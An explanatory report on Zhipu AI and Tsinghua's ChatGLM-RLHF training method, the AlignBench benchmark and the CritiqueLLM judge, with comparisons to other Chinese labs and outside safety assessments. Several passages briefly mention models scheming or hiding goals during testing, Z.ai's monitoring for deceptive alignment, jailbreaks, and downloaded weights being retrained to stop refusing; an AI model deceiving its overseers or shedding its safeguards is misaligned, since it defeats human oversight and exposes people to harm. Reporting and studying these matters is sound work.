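# The ChatGLM alignment research of Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University: ChatGLM-RLHF, AlignBench and CritiqueLLM

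## What did Zhipu and Tsinghua mean by alignment, and how did their work compare with other Chinese efforts?

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, develops the GLM series of large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, before any other major Chinese AI developer, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable model then available for anyone to download.

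In 2023 and 2024, when the company's main product was a chatbot named ChatGLM, its staff worked with two Tsinghua research groups on alignment, which in the broadest sense means getting a model to behave as people want. The Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) publishes its code on GitHub under the name THUDM. The Conversational Artificial Intelligence group (CoAI) studies dialogue and text generation. The main dates are these:

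- **March 2021.** Zhipu starts to release GLM models.
- **August 2022.** Tsinghua and Zhipu release GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It can continue a text but has had no training as an assistant.
- **March 2023.** ChatGLM follows, together with a small downloadable version, ChatGLM-6B.
- **November 2023.** Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *AlignBench*, publish a test of how well models answer Chinese-speaking users. In the same month Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIQUELLM*, present a model that grades other models' answers, and AlignBench is one of the tests they try it on.
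- **April 2024.** Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe how they trained ChatGLM on people's choices between answers.

Largely the same people made the training method (ChatGLM-RLHF), the benchmark (AlignBench) and the evaluation model (CritiqueLLM). Five researchers are named on all three papers: Xiao Liu, Minlie Huang, Hongning Wang, Jie Tang and Yuxiao Dong. Eleven of CritiqueLLM's twelve authors had also worked on AlignBench. KEG's Dong and Tang were the corresponding authors for AlignBench, while CoAI led CritiqueLLM, with Huang as corresponding author. On each of those two papers, six authors did the work as interns at Zhipu. Such overlap is not unusual for a company that grew out of a university department, but it makes agreement between the three works weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

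### How a model learns from preferences

A freshly pretrained model continues text well but is bad at following instructions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to many prompts and the model learns to imitate them. The resulting SFT model answers questions, though not always helpfully or safely.

Training a model to imitate human answers gets more expensive as the model improves, because people have to write better answers than the model already gives. Hou and colleagues point out that judging answers is easier than writing them. One of their sample prompts asks for a three-day itinerary in Beijing on a budget of under 5,000. Suppose the model produces a plain plan costing 4,600 and a longer, more charming one costing 6,200. Few people could write the perfect itinerary on demand, but most can see that the plain plan does what the user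 asked and would choose it.

A reward model, trained on many such choices, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, r. The training assumes that the chance a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the plain plan scores 1.5 and the charming one 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks the plain one. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices that people made.

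In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model drifts from the SFT model, limits how much the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

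An LLM judge is a language model, often a general one such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that does a related job at a different stage. It receives a question, an answer and grading instructions, and writes a critique consisting of an explanation and a score or choice. Researchers use judges mainly to compare finished models, because paying people to read thousands of long answers every time a model changes is slow and costly.

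### Whose wishes, and which risks

Hou and colleagues say RLHF aims for "more helpful, more accurate, and safer responses". They told their annotators that helpfulness covered meeting every requirement in the prompt, getting the facts right, reasoning consistently and writing fluently, so an answer that switched between Chinese and English lost credit. Safety covered harmful or toxic content and content that might provoke controversy. The annotators weighed all of this and picked the better answer overall, and the reward model learned only from that choice.

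Chinese law probably helps explain why controversy is included. Rules issued in 2023 require providers of public chatbots to remove unlawful content promptly, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report to the authorities. For a company running such a service, an answer that causes controversy is a product defect, much like a wrong answer.

AlignBench largely leaves safety out of alignment. Liu and colleagues describe alignment as what gives a model a "strong grasping of human intentions and preferences", and none of their eight question categories concerns safety. They also required the questions themselves to be safe and free of sensitive matter, so a model that would help with any crime could still score very well. Of the 683 questions, 328 test mathematics, logical reasoning or professional knowledge, so almost half of the "alignment" score depends on whether the model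 answers correctly. For CritiqueLLM, Ke and colleagues took over the eight categories and added code generation and multilingual ability. They describe the whole set as instruction following, which is arguably the better name.

Many researchers use "alignment" for a different problem. They worry that a capable model may come to pursue goals its developers never intended and hide this during testing. None of the three works addresses this problem, and their methods could not easily be extended to it, because a reward model or a judge scores only the text of an answer. Two models that write the same text get the same score, even if they would behave differently when not being graded.

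This was a reasonable choice of problem in 2023. Hou and colleagues trained models with 6 and 32 billion parameters, whose everyday failures were making up facts and ignoring instructions rather than long-term scheming. But other researchers in China were working on different problems. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the preceding half year, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. The topics included making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. In July 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a new edition of the report.

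### What other Chinese groups optimised and measured

Peking University's training method differed most sharply from Zhipu and Tsinghua's. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to compare each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model R, and the harmlessness comparisons trained a separate cost model C. Training then aimed to maximise the average of R while keeping the average of C below a limit d. In practice, the algorithm maximises R − λC and adjusts the weight λ during training. λ rises when answers become too harmful, which gives safety more weight, and falls when they are comfortably within the limit.

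Zhipu's scheme also involves a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but annotators make it implicitly. If a reviewer prefers a useful answer with a slightly risky detail to a bland refusal, the reward model learns from that choice, but there is no record of how the reviewer weighed the two. Nobody can later give safety more weight without collecting new choices or adding some other correction. The scheme is simpler, though, because annotators answer one question and developers train one model, with no second model's errors to manage. Dai and colleagues worked with a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Hou and colleagues had to keep a public service running, and they complain that almost all the open work on PPO used small models or trained only a fraction of the parameters.

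Researchers at Fudan University had studied the instability of PPO itself. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) examined the algorithm on 7-billion-parameter models to find which details keep training from collapsing. They recommended a variant, PPO-max, that relies heavily on limiting how far the model may drift. Their question is closer to Zhipu's than the Peking group's is. Both Fudan and Zhipu wanted reward-based training to be stable, and neither proposed a new account of what the reward should represent.

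Like Zhipu, the big Chinese developers mostly optimised for a general preference for better answers, but their methods differed. Alibaba trained its first Qwen models (2023) with SFT, a reward model and PPO. DeepSeek used DPO for its first general model, DeepSeek LLM (2024), and reported that this improved open-ended writing but barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's approach with InternLM2 (2024) falls somewhere between Zhipu's and Peking's. The laboratory used a single reward model and gave it different written instructions depending on the kind of preference to apply to a given prompt. This keeps some separation between helpfulness and harmlessness without a second model. Liu and colleagues list Qwen and DeepSeek among the models whose developers adopted AlignBench, so Zhipu was not alone in its broad, user-centred sense of alignment.

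Researchers from Tsinghua and Zhipu, including Liu, Tang and Huang, also produced *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023). It has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English on seven subjects, among them offensive language, bias, illegal activities, mental health and privacy. The group therefore did measure safety, but left it out of AlignBench, the test it labelled alignment. SafetyBench tests whether a model can recognise safe conduct by choosing the safe option from a list, but a model that can do this may still write something harmful when a user asks.

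### What Zhipu has promised, and how outsiders grade it

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a month after the ChatGLM-RLHF paper appeared. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework that defines when a severe risk from one of their models would become intolerable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu had not published one, which the company confirmed in its answers to the Institute's survey.

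The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and a panel of seven outside experts grades the companies. In July 2026 the panel gave Z.ai a D−, or 0.88 out of 4.3, which put it fifth of nine companies and 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had given Z.ai a D, or 1.12, in December 2025. The drop is hard to interpret because the scores average a few personal judgements and the Institute added two indicators in between. The F for existential safety is easier to interpret. For that domain, the Institute counted each company's technical research publications relevant to extreme risks up to the end of May 2026, and found 46 for Anthropic, four for Alibaba and none for Z.ai.

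Leaving CritiqueLLM out of the count seems right, though zero may be slightly too strict. Ke and colleagues wanted a cheaper substitute for GPT-4 and did not study cases where people cannot judge an answer themselves. But the Institute's definition includes "scalable oversight", which covers using models to help people supervise other models, and a trained critic such as CritiqueLLM is at least related to that work.

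Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, Z.ai replied to the survey. It reported a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff who work on immediate product safety by stopping jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) and building filters. This is the same idea of safety as in the 2024 annotation guidelines. Beyond product safety, the company said that it logs and analyses all internal use of its models, and has formal risk procedures for internal use that cover scheming, where a model appears aligned while pursuing other goals. It also said that it had fine-tuned a model specifically to test for deceptive alignment or autonomy. It said it had an internal plan for keeping a future human-level system under control, but had not published it because the field was moving fast and many solutions remained uncertain. The Institute found no public plan for the internal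 monitoring, so for now these statements rest on the company's word.

The reviewers credited Z.ai with more openness than its Chinese peers, but thought its grade owed more to Chinese regulation than to the company's own initiative. One called reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is a partial exception because he signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Institute found no signatures from the corporate leadership of the other eight companies. Zhang's signature doesn't commit Z.ai to anything specific, but the Institute, which organised the statement, counts it in the company's favour.

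CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so the tests did not include any extra filters on Z.ai's commercial service. Such filters would not apply to a downloaded copy, and anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing.

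Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, which is normal among its competitors. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Z.ai, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

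## How was ChatGLM trained on human preferences, and how much did it improve?

Hou and colleagues first selected the prompts for which annotators would compare pairs of answers. They listed the kinds of requests users make, collected enough prompts of each kind, and used a classifier to check whether each prompt had a clear intention and sensible wording, and whether a model could answer it. A request for a Beijing itinerary passed, but one for tomorrow's winning lottery number failed, as did "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree", which contains no request.

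Annotators then chose between two answers to each prompt. The answers came from several chat models with varied sampling settings, because the reward model would have to score both good and bad writing. The team threw out ties and cycles (where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), then trained the reward model on 221,866 comparisons. Each comparison has one overall label, without the separate safety label used in Safe RLHF.

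### Training the reward model

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, adapted to output a score instead of text. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

σ is the earlier formula that turned the plain plan's one-point lead into a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chose that plan, and 1.31 if the annotator chose the charming one. With the larger loss, training makes a bigger adjustment to reduce the plain plan's lead.

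People tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can do fairly well just by favouring length. To prevent this, Hou and colleagues grouped the comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. Balancing only the dataset as a whole would be weaker, because length could still help predict the winner if, for example, answers 20 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one) mostly lost and answers 300 tokens longer mostly won. The team does not report how much the balancing changed the reward model.

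The first loss term depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the scores can drift. A second term, r(x, y_w)² + r(x, y_l)², pulls them towards zero. This penalty is 2.5 for scores of 1.5 and 0.5, but 0.5 for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same gap.

On an internal test set, the 32-billion-parameter (32B) reward model matched people's choices 65% of the time and the 6B one 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. That was normal for the period: Meta's 70B reward model for Llama 2 had reached about 64% on Meta's own test. The 32B model matched only 68% of the choices in its training data, which suggests that many pairs were close calls or that annotators disagreed. A noisy reward can still improve a model because random errors partly cancel over thousands of answers, though systematic errors, such as a bias toward longer answers, do not.

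### PPO and the reference reward

Before reinforcement learning, the team had the model write several answers to each prompt and dropped prompts whose answers all received similar rewards. If every answer to a simple factual question scores about 2.1, for example, the model can learn almost nothing from that question during PPO.

During PPO the model writes a new answer y, and the usual reward for it is

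R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the SFT model's probability. The second term is the KL penalty. If training has made an answer ten times more likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the penalty is β times that.

The trouble is that rewards for different prompts are not comparable. The reward model learned only from gaps between answers to the same prompt, and Hou and colleagues found that its scores varied widely between tasks and even within one task. Their remedy was to generate one answer to each prompt in advance and subtract its reward, the reference reward, from that of every new answer:

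R(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Some invented numbers, leaving out the KL penalty, show the effect:

| Prompt | New answer | Reward | Reference reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | Better poem | 3.2 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| Write a poem | Worse poem | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Solve a maths problem | Correct solution | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Solve a maths problem | Wrong solution | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

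The worse poem's raw reward is 3.1 points higher than the correct solution's. After the subtraction, both good answers have positive rewards and both bad ones have negative rewards.

It may seem that this changes what the model is learning to do, but on average it does not. In its basic form, reinforcement learning moves the parameters along the policy gradient, the average of r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x), where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes answer y likelier. Subtracting any quantity b(x) that depends only on the prompt removes this from the average:

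Σ_y π(y|x) b(x) ∇log π(y|x) = b(x) Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇log π equals ∇π / π. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 for any parameters. The reference reward can serve as b(x) because the team generated the reference answer beforehand, so its score does not depend on the new answer.

The subtraction changes how noisy the updates are. Suppose the model writes the two poems equally often and has a single parameter, for which ∇log π is +0.5 for the better poem and −0.5 for the worse. Without the subtraction, the update is 1.6 if the model writes the better poem and −1.3 if it writes the worse. These average 0.15, but the −1.3 update makes the worse poem more likely. With the subtraction, the updates are 0.1 and 0.2, which also average 0.15, and both make the better poem more likely. However, an unlucky reference can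 increase the noise. If the pre-generated poem had scored 9, the updates would have been −2.9 and 3.2.

The reference reward therefore cannot fix a reward model that ranks answers to the same prompt wrongly. If the reward model overrates long poems, they still score higher than short ones. PPO also normally trains a critic, a model that estimates the expected reward, and subtracts that estimate from the reward. Zhipu's version did this too. An accurate critic has much the same effect as the reference reward, so the reference reward probably matters most early in training, before the critic is accurate.

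The evidence that the reference reward helped is thin. Hou and colleagues trained the 32B model with and without it, and the reward improved similarly in both runs. The text doesn't compare the quality of the two models' answers. With the reference reward, training started from a reward near zero, which they say made it more stable. But that starting point follows from the arithmetic, since the new answers and the pre-generated ones initially come from almost the same model. They also write that KL divergence, the average of the log ratio in the penalty, rose much less in the run *without* the reference reward, "thereby drifting less far from the original SFT model, as expected". Read literally, that counts against their method. They may have swapped the two runs by mistake, but the text gives no KL values to check this against, so the drift claim can't be used as evidence either way.

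### Forgetting, and the DPO alternative

Training on preferences also damaged some of the SFT model's abilities. The model had learned to answer "ChatGLM" when asked who it was, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also produced broken JSON, a structured text format that other software must be able to read. A person comparing two essays would rarely notice either fault, but both matter in a commercial product.

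The team addressed this by continuing some supervised training during PPO. Each step added a separately weighted loss of −log π(y|x) on a small set of human-annotated answers to such tasks. Hou and colleagues present this as a way to reduce forgetting, but they don't report how many JSON errors the model made before and after.

PPO was expensive. For the 32B model it took at least eight servers with eight A100 chips each, for two to three days, and writing new answers generally took more than 80% of training time. DPO avoids that cost because its pairs are fixed in advance. Zhipu still used a reward model, to choose pairs of answers with different rewards. Training then minimised

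L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)]).

The DPO loss falls when the better answer gains more probability, relative to the SFT model, than the worse one. Using the reward model to choose the pairs let the team make new training data without new annotation, but the reward model's mistakes then affected DPO, as they did PPO.

### How much did ChatGLM improve?

On AlignBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Hou and colleagues report these scores:

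| Category | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B PPO | 6B SFT | 6B DPO | 6B PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 | 4.80 | 5.64 | 5.93 |
| Advanced Chinese | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 | 5.17 | 4.60 | 5.08 |
| Fundamental language | 6.53 | 6.87 | 7.06 | 5.21 | 4.94 | 5.28 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 | 2.71 | 3.41 | 3.57 |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 | 6.72 | 6.85 | 7.13 |
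| Open questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 | 6.55 | 7.29 | 6.84 |
| Role play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 | 6.34 | 6.66 | 6.16 |
| Logical reasoning | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 | 4.02 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| **Overall** | **6.37** | **6.68** | **6.75** | **4.58** | **4.80** | **4.90** |

ChatGLM-RLHF concludes that the 32B model gained mostly in writing, open questions and role play, and that human preferences teach style better than reasoning. The DPO results fit this conclusion well. With PPO, the model did improve most on open questions, but it improved by 0.60 in logical reasoning, slightly more than in role play and clearly more than in writing. The 6B model gained most from PPO in professional knowledge and mathematics, and got worse at role play. Because the pattern differs so much between the two model sizes, it only weakly supports a general claim about what preferences can teach.

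PPO beat DPO by 0.07 points at 32B and 0.10 at 6B. Without error bars or repeated training runs, those margins could easily be noise, although both favor PPO.

The human test is better evidence. Evaluators compared the 32B PPO and SFT models on 400 Chinese prompts, 50 from each of eight areas. Two people judged each prompt, with generous rules for calling a tie. PPO won 30% of the comparisons, tied 55% and lost 15%, so the "15% more wins" in the abstract is a gap of 15 percentage points. PPO won on roughly 120 prompts and lost on roughly 60, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck.

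The split between style and reasoning is clearer in the human evaluation. PPO won 40% and lost 8% of comparisons in creative writing, but in mathematics it won 16% and lost 14%, a difference of about one prompt. In logic it won 20% and lost 16%, which gives little support to the large gain in GPT-4's grades. It won 22% and lost 6% in programming, but those prompts mainly asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up a software package on Linux. Hou and colleagues say that the reward model still struggled to find errors in code.

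Length may account for part of the improvement. The 32B model's average answer grew from 306 tokens to 380 with PPO and 411 with DPO. GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher marks, and people have a similar bias, so length could have raised the scores in both tests. ChatGLM-RLHF acknowledges that this may have inflated the scores for creative writing, but it does not compare answers of similar length.

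ChatGLM-RLHF overlooks some evidence from the 6B model that the gains were not just due to longer answers. It states that every trained model wrote longer answers than the SFT model, but its own figures show that the 6B PPO model's answers averaged 237 tokens, compared with 255 for the SFT model. The PPO model still scored higher on AlignBench, at 4.90 compared with 4.58. The 6B DPO model averaged 428 tokens and scored lower than the PPO model.

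No reported results support the claim that training made ChatGLM safer. Neither AlignBench nor the human test had a safety category, and the paper reports no separate safety test. The annotators did take safety into account, so some improvement is plausible.

### Would more of the same have helped?

In December 2024, nine of the eleven ChatGLM-RLHF researchers and one new colleague published *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), a study of the effects of putting more data and computing power into RLHF. They trained more than 20 models, with 9B to 200B parameters, and changed the earlier method in two ways. First, they added right-or-wrong labels in mathematics and programming to the human preferences used to train the reward model. Second, instead of subtracting one reference reward, they sampled several new answers to each prompt, subtracted the average reward from each answer's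 reward and divided the result by the standard deviation.

The average reward of several answers is less likely to be unusually high or low than the reward of a single pre-generated answer. The division also gives both prompts in the invented example equal weight. The rewards for the two poems become +1 and −1, and so do those for the two maths solutions, even though the original gaps were different.

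Scaling up the training soon brought smaller gains. Going from one sampled answer per prompt to four usually helped, but going on to 16 added little, and it caused a significant drop on AlignBench, which was tested without mathematics and reasoning to focus on general preferences. The 9B reward model also did better on that test than the 32B one, perhaps because the larger model fitted the noise in people's choices. With more than 200,000 training prompts, the reward kept rising while results in mathematics and programming levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when the researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%.

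Larger models also gained less. With a 32B reward model, scores on reasoning tests improved by an average of 4.4% for a 9B model but only 1.9% for a 200B one. This may be partly because larger models start from higher scores, but Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards are the main obstacle. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares answers within a group and needs no critic, performed about as well as PPO, although it drifted further from the SFT model and lengthened answers more.

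### From annotators to checkable tasks

Later GLM models relied much more on rewards that do not depend on human preferences. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025 according to Z.ai's release notes, *New Released*, was trained on mathematics, science and programming problems with checkable answers. It was also trained as an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps. It was rewarded for correct final answers in web searches and for code that passed its tests in software repairs.

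GLM-4.5's general training still used human preferences. Annotators compared answers for instruction following, safety and accuracy, and the developers trained a reward model on their choices, but the reward now also included fixed rules and grades from other models. The developers also targeted rare faults such as mixed languages and bad formatting. Because these often appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, they collected prompts likely to trigger them and penalised the faults in the resulting answers.

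*GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer sequence that starts with SFT and continues with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general conversation. In the reasoning stage, a judge model or another evaluation system marks each answer right or wrong. GRPO compares 32 answers to the same problem, and the team removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement. Removing the penalty is easier to justify when the reward is reliable and harder to exploit. The agent stage uses more than 10,000 real software engineering environments, along with terminal and search tasks.

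The conversation stage aims for correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks such as translation. Safety, which the ChatGLM annotators had to weigh, is not a separate aim. The reward comes from rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models, which use a language model to evaluate an answer. Zeng and colleagues say that conventional reward models are steadier but easier to exploit. Their account of this stage does not mention people choosing between pairs of answers. People mainly write answers that serve as examples of style, because training on machine-written text alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose. Using people as writers partly reverses the 2024 argument that judging answers is cheaper than writing them.

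Forgetting was still a problem, so GLM-5 has a final training stage to reverse it. The model writes answers to prompts from earlier stages, and saved versions of the model from those stages serve as teachers. For each token, the training signal is log(π_teacher / π), which is positive when the teacher gives that token a higher probability than the current model. This stage can restore whatever the teachers did well on the sampled prompts, whereas the extra SFT loss in ChatGLM protected a few chosen tasks.

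GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, shows that training after the base model can now bring large gains. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai as saying, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". The model has the same base as GLM-5.2 but raised the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 46.2 to 66.9, according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*. So the plateau of 2024 was not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. It looks more like a limit on learning from a noisy reward model, though GLM-5.3 also differs from the 2024 models in size, data and much else.

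Z.ai describes the new training tasks as closer to "real units of expert work" in a blog post quoted by Constellation Research. The company needed more of these tasks than its developers could build, so it had agents build training environments and sometimes reward signals, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's work. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdict only if the grader passed a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. This check is stricter than the 65% agreement with people that was good enough for ChatGLM, but it works only where a correct solution exists. The training also increased the model's hacking ability faster than Z.ai had expected, according to the model card, and the company delayed releasing the weights because of the risk.

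GLM-5.4, the newest model, appeared on 23 November 2026. Its announcement mainly describes the architecture, in which some layers run more than once to add computation without adding parameters. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Z.ai's plan to release the weights after "necessary safety hardening". Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, points out that the announcement contains no benchmark scores for the model itself, and TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported at launch that there was no full technical introduction yet. It is therefore unknown how much human preferences contributed to this model.

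## How does AlignBench grade Chinese answers, and how far can its scores be trusted?

Part of the evidence that preference training improved ChatGLM was a 0.38-point rise on AlignBench. The strength of that evidence depends on which questions the test contains, how the judge grades the answers, and how the grades are combined into one score.

### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues took questions from two sources: requests typical of the team's own chat service, and difficult problems that researchers wrote. A sample mathematics question that Liu and colleagues published with their code describes a string of beads that repeats two red, three green and four yellow, and asks for the colour of the 600th. (It is yellow, because 600 divided by 9 leaves a remainder of 6.)

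Each question had to set a clear task, read fluently and be hard for most models. AlignBench excludes unsafe and sensitive questions, so it can't show whether a model needlessly refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The judge is instructed to give harmful answers 1 or 2 out of 10, but harmless questions rarely lead to harmful answers. Zhipu used SafetyBench to test GLM-4's safety, according to *ChatGLM* (2024), the company's report on its models up to that point.

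Every question comes with a reference answer. Annotators found these too hard to write from scratch, so GPT-4 drafted them and the annotators checked and corrected the drafts. For knowledge-intensive questions, which make up 66.5% of the test, the annotators also searched the web and recorded each supporting page's URL and a quotation from it. The 454 questions in professional knowledge, mathematics, logic, fundamental language and advanced Chinese make up the same share of the test.

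A reference answer can be disputable even when it is backed by web evidence. One question is whether the clarinet and the soprano saxophone are in the same key. The annotators quoted two entries from Baidu's online encyclopedia and concluded that the keys differ, because clarinets come in B flat, A and C, while the soprano saxophone is usually in B flat. But the most common clarinet is also in B flat, so a model could reasonably answer "yes, both are usually in B flat" and contradict the reference.

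To keep the test difficult, the team had GPT-3.5, ChatGLM and SparkDesk (a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek) answer the candidate questions. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the team discarded the half of the questions with the highest average scores. Some questions will have stayed in only because these three models happened to answer them badly, so the three probably score a little lower than equally good models that weren't used in the filtering, such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

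That would count against Zhipu's own model, although ChatGLM's developers knew best what users of their chat service ask for. GPT-4 is in the most favorable position because it drafted the reference answers, graded the filtering round and judges the final answers, and because the questions were not chosen to target its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues do not measure any of these effects.

### What the judge does

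AlignBench uses pointwise grading, so the judge sees one answer at a time. Pairwise grading of 17 models would take 136 comparisons per question, and judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the pair.

The standard judge is GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and works through three steps:

1. It compares the answer with the reference and explains any shortcomings.
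2. It discusses the answer on four or five dimensions and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Factual correctness and meeting the user's needs always count. Mathematics and logic add coherence and completeness, for example, while writing and role play add coherence, creativity and richness.
3. It gives an overall score from 1 to 10, as strictly as possible. Correctness and the user's needs should dominate, but there is no formula for combining the dimensions.

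The prompt ties the overall score to these bands:

| Score | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Irrelevant, fundamentally wrong or harmful |
| 3–4 | No serious errors, but poor and does not meet the user's needs |
| 5–6 | Basically meets the user's needs, but is weak on some dimensions |
| 7–8 | About as good as the reference answer |
| 9–10 | Much better than the reference and close to perfect on every dimension |

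The reference answer counts as an 8, which gives the judge a fixed point on the scale. Liu and colleagues found that the judge gave far fewer 9s and 10s with this fixed point, which brought the spread of its scores closer to that of human graders.

AlignBench illustrates the benefit of its grading prompt with a question that asks for the integral of xⁿ from 0 to 1, where n is a positive integer. The correct answer is 1/(n + 1). A model worked out the cases n = 1 to 5, guessed a general formula equal to 1/n, and offered a proof by induction. With a general grading prompt, GPT-4 praised the method, called the wrong formula a small error and gave the response a score of 7. With the AlignBench prompt, GPT-4 gave it 2 for correctness, 2 for meeting the user's needs, 6 for coherence, 2 for completeness and 3 overall.

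The second grade is much better but still generous, because the bands require a 1 or 2 for a fundamental error. The 6 for coherence is also hard to defend, because the model calculated 1/3 for n = 2 but its own formula gives 1/2. Scoring each dimension separately kept the long working from hiding the wrong result, but GPT-4 didn't check the working closely.

### How the scores add up

AlignBench does not count all questions equally. It averages mathematics and logic into a reasoning score, averages the other six categories into a language score, and takes the mean of the two. These are the weights, with three of the 2023 results:

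| Category | Questions | Share of overall score | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | ChatGLM-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 112 | 25% | 7.80 | 7.56 | 4.74 |
| Logical reasoning | 92 | 25% | 7.66 | 7.37 | 5.26 |
| Fundamental language | 68 | 8.3% | 7.99 | 7.81 | 6.82 |
| Advanced Chinese | 58 | 8.3% | 7.33 | 6.93 | 7.17 |
| Open questions | 38 | 8.3% | 8.61 | 7.42 | 8.16 |
| Writing | 75 | 8.3% | 8.67 | 7.93 | 7.77 |
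| Role play | 116 | 8.3% | 8.47 | 7.51 | 7.76 |
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 8.3% | 8.65 | 7.94 | 7.24 |
| **Overall** | **683** | **100%** | **8.01** | **7.53** | **6.24** |

GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning score is (7.80 + 7.66) / 2 = 7.73. Its six language scores average 8.29, so its overall score is (7.73 + 8.29) / 2 = 8.01.

AlignBench's overall score gives half its weight to 204 of the 683 questions, and one logic question counts about four times as much as one on professional knowledge. ChatGLM-Turbo trailed GPT-4 by 1.29 points overall, but the gap would be about 0.89 if every question counted equally. In language, it trailed by only 0.10 (7.49 against 7.59). The weighting also affects the 0.38-point rise from preference training, since 0.15 of it came from logic, where human evaluators saw little improvement.

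Weighting reasoning heavily is defensible, because a model's score then depends on whether its answers are right as well as pleasant. But the overall score is a poor guide for someone who wants a writing assistant.

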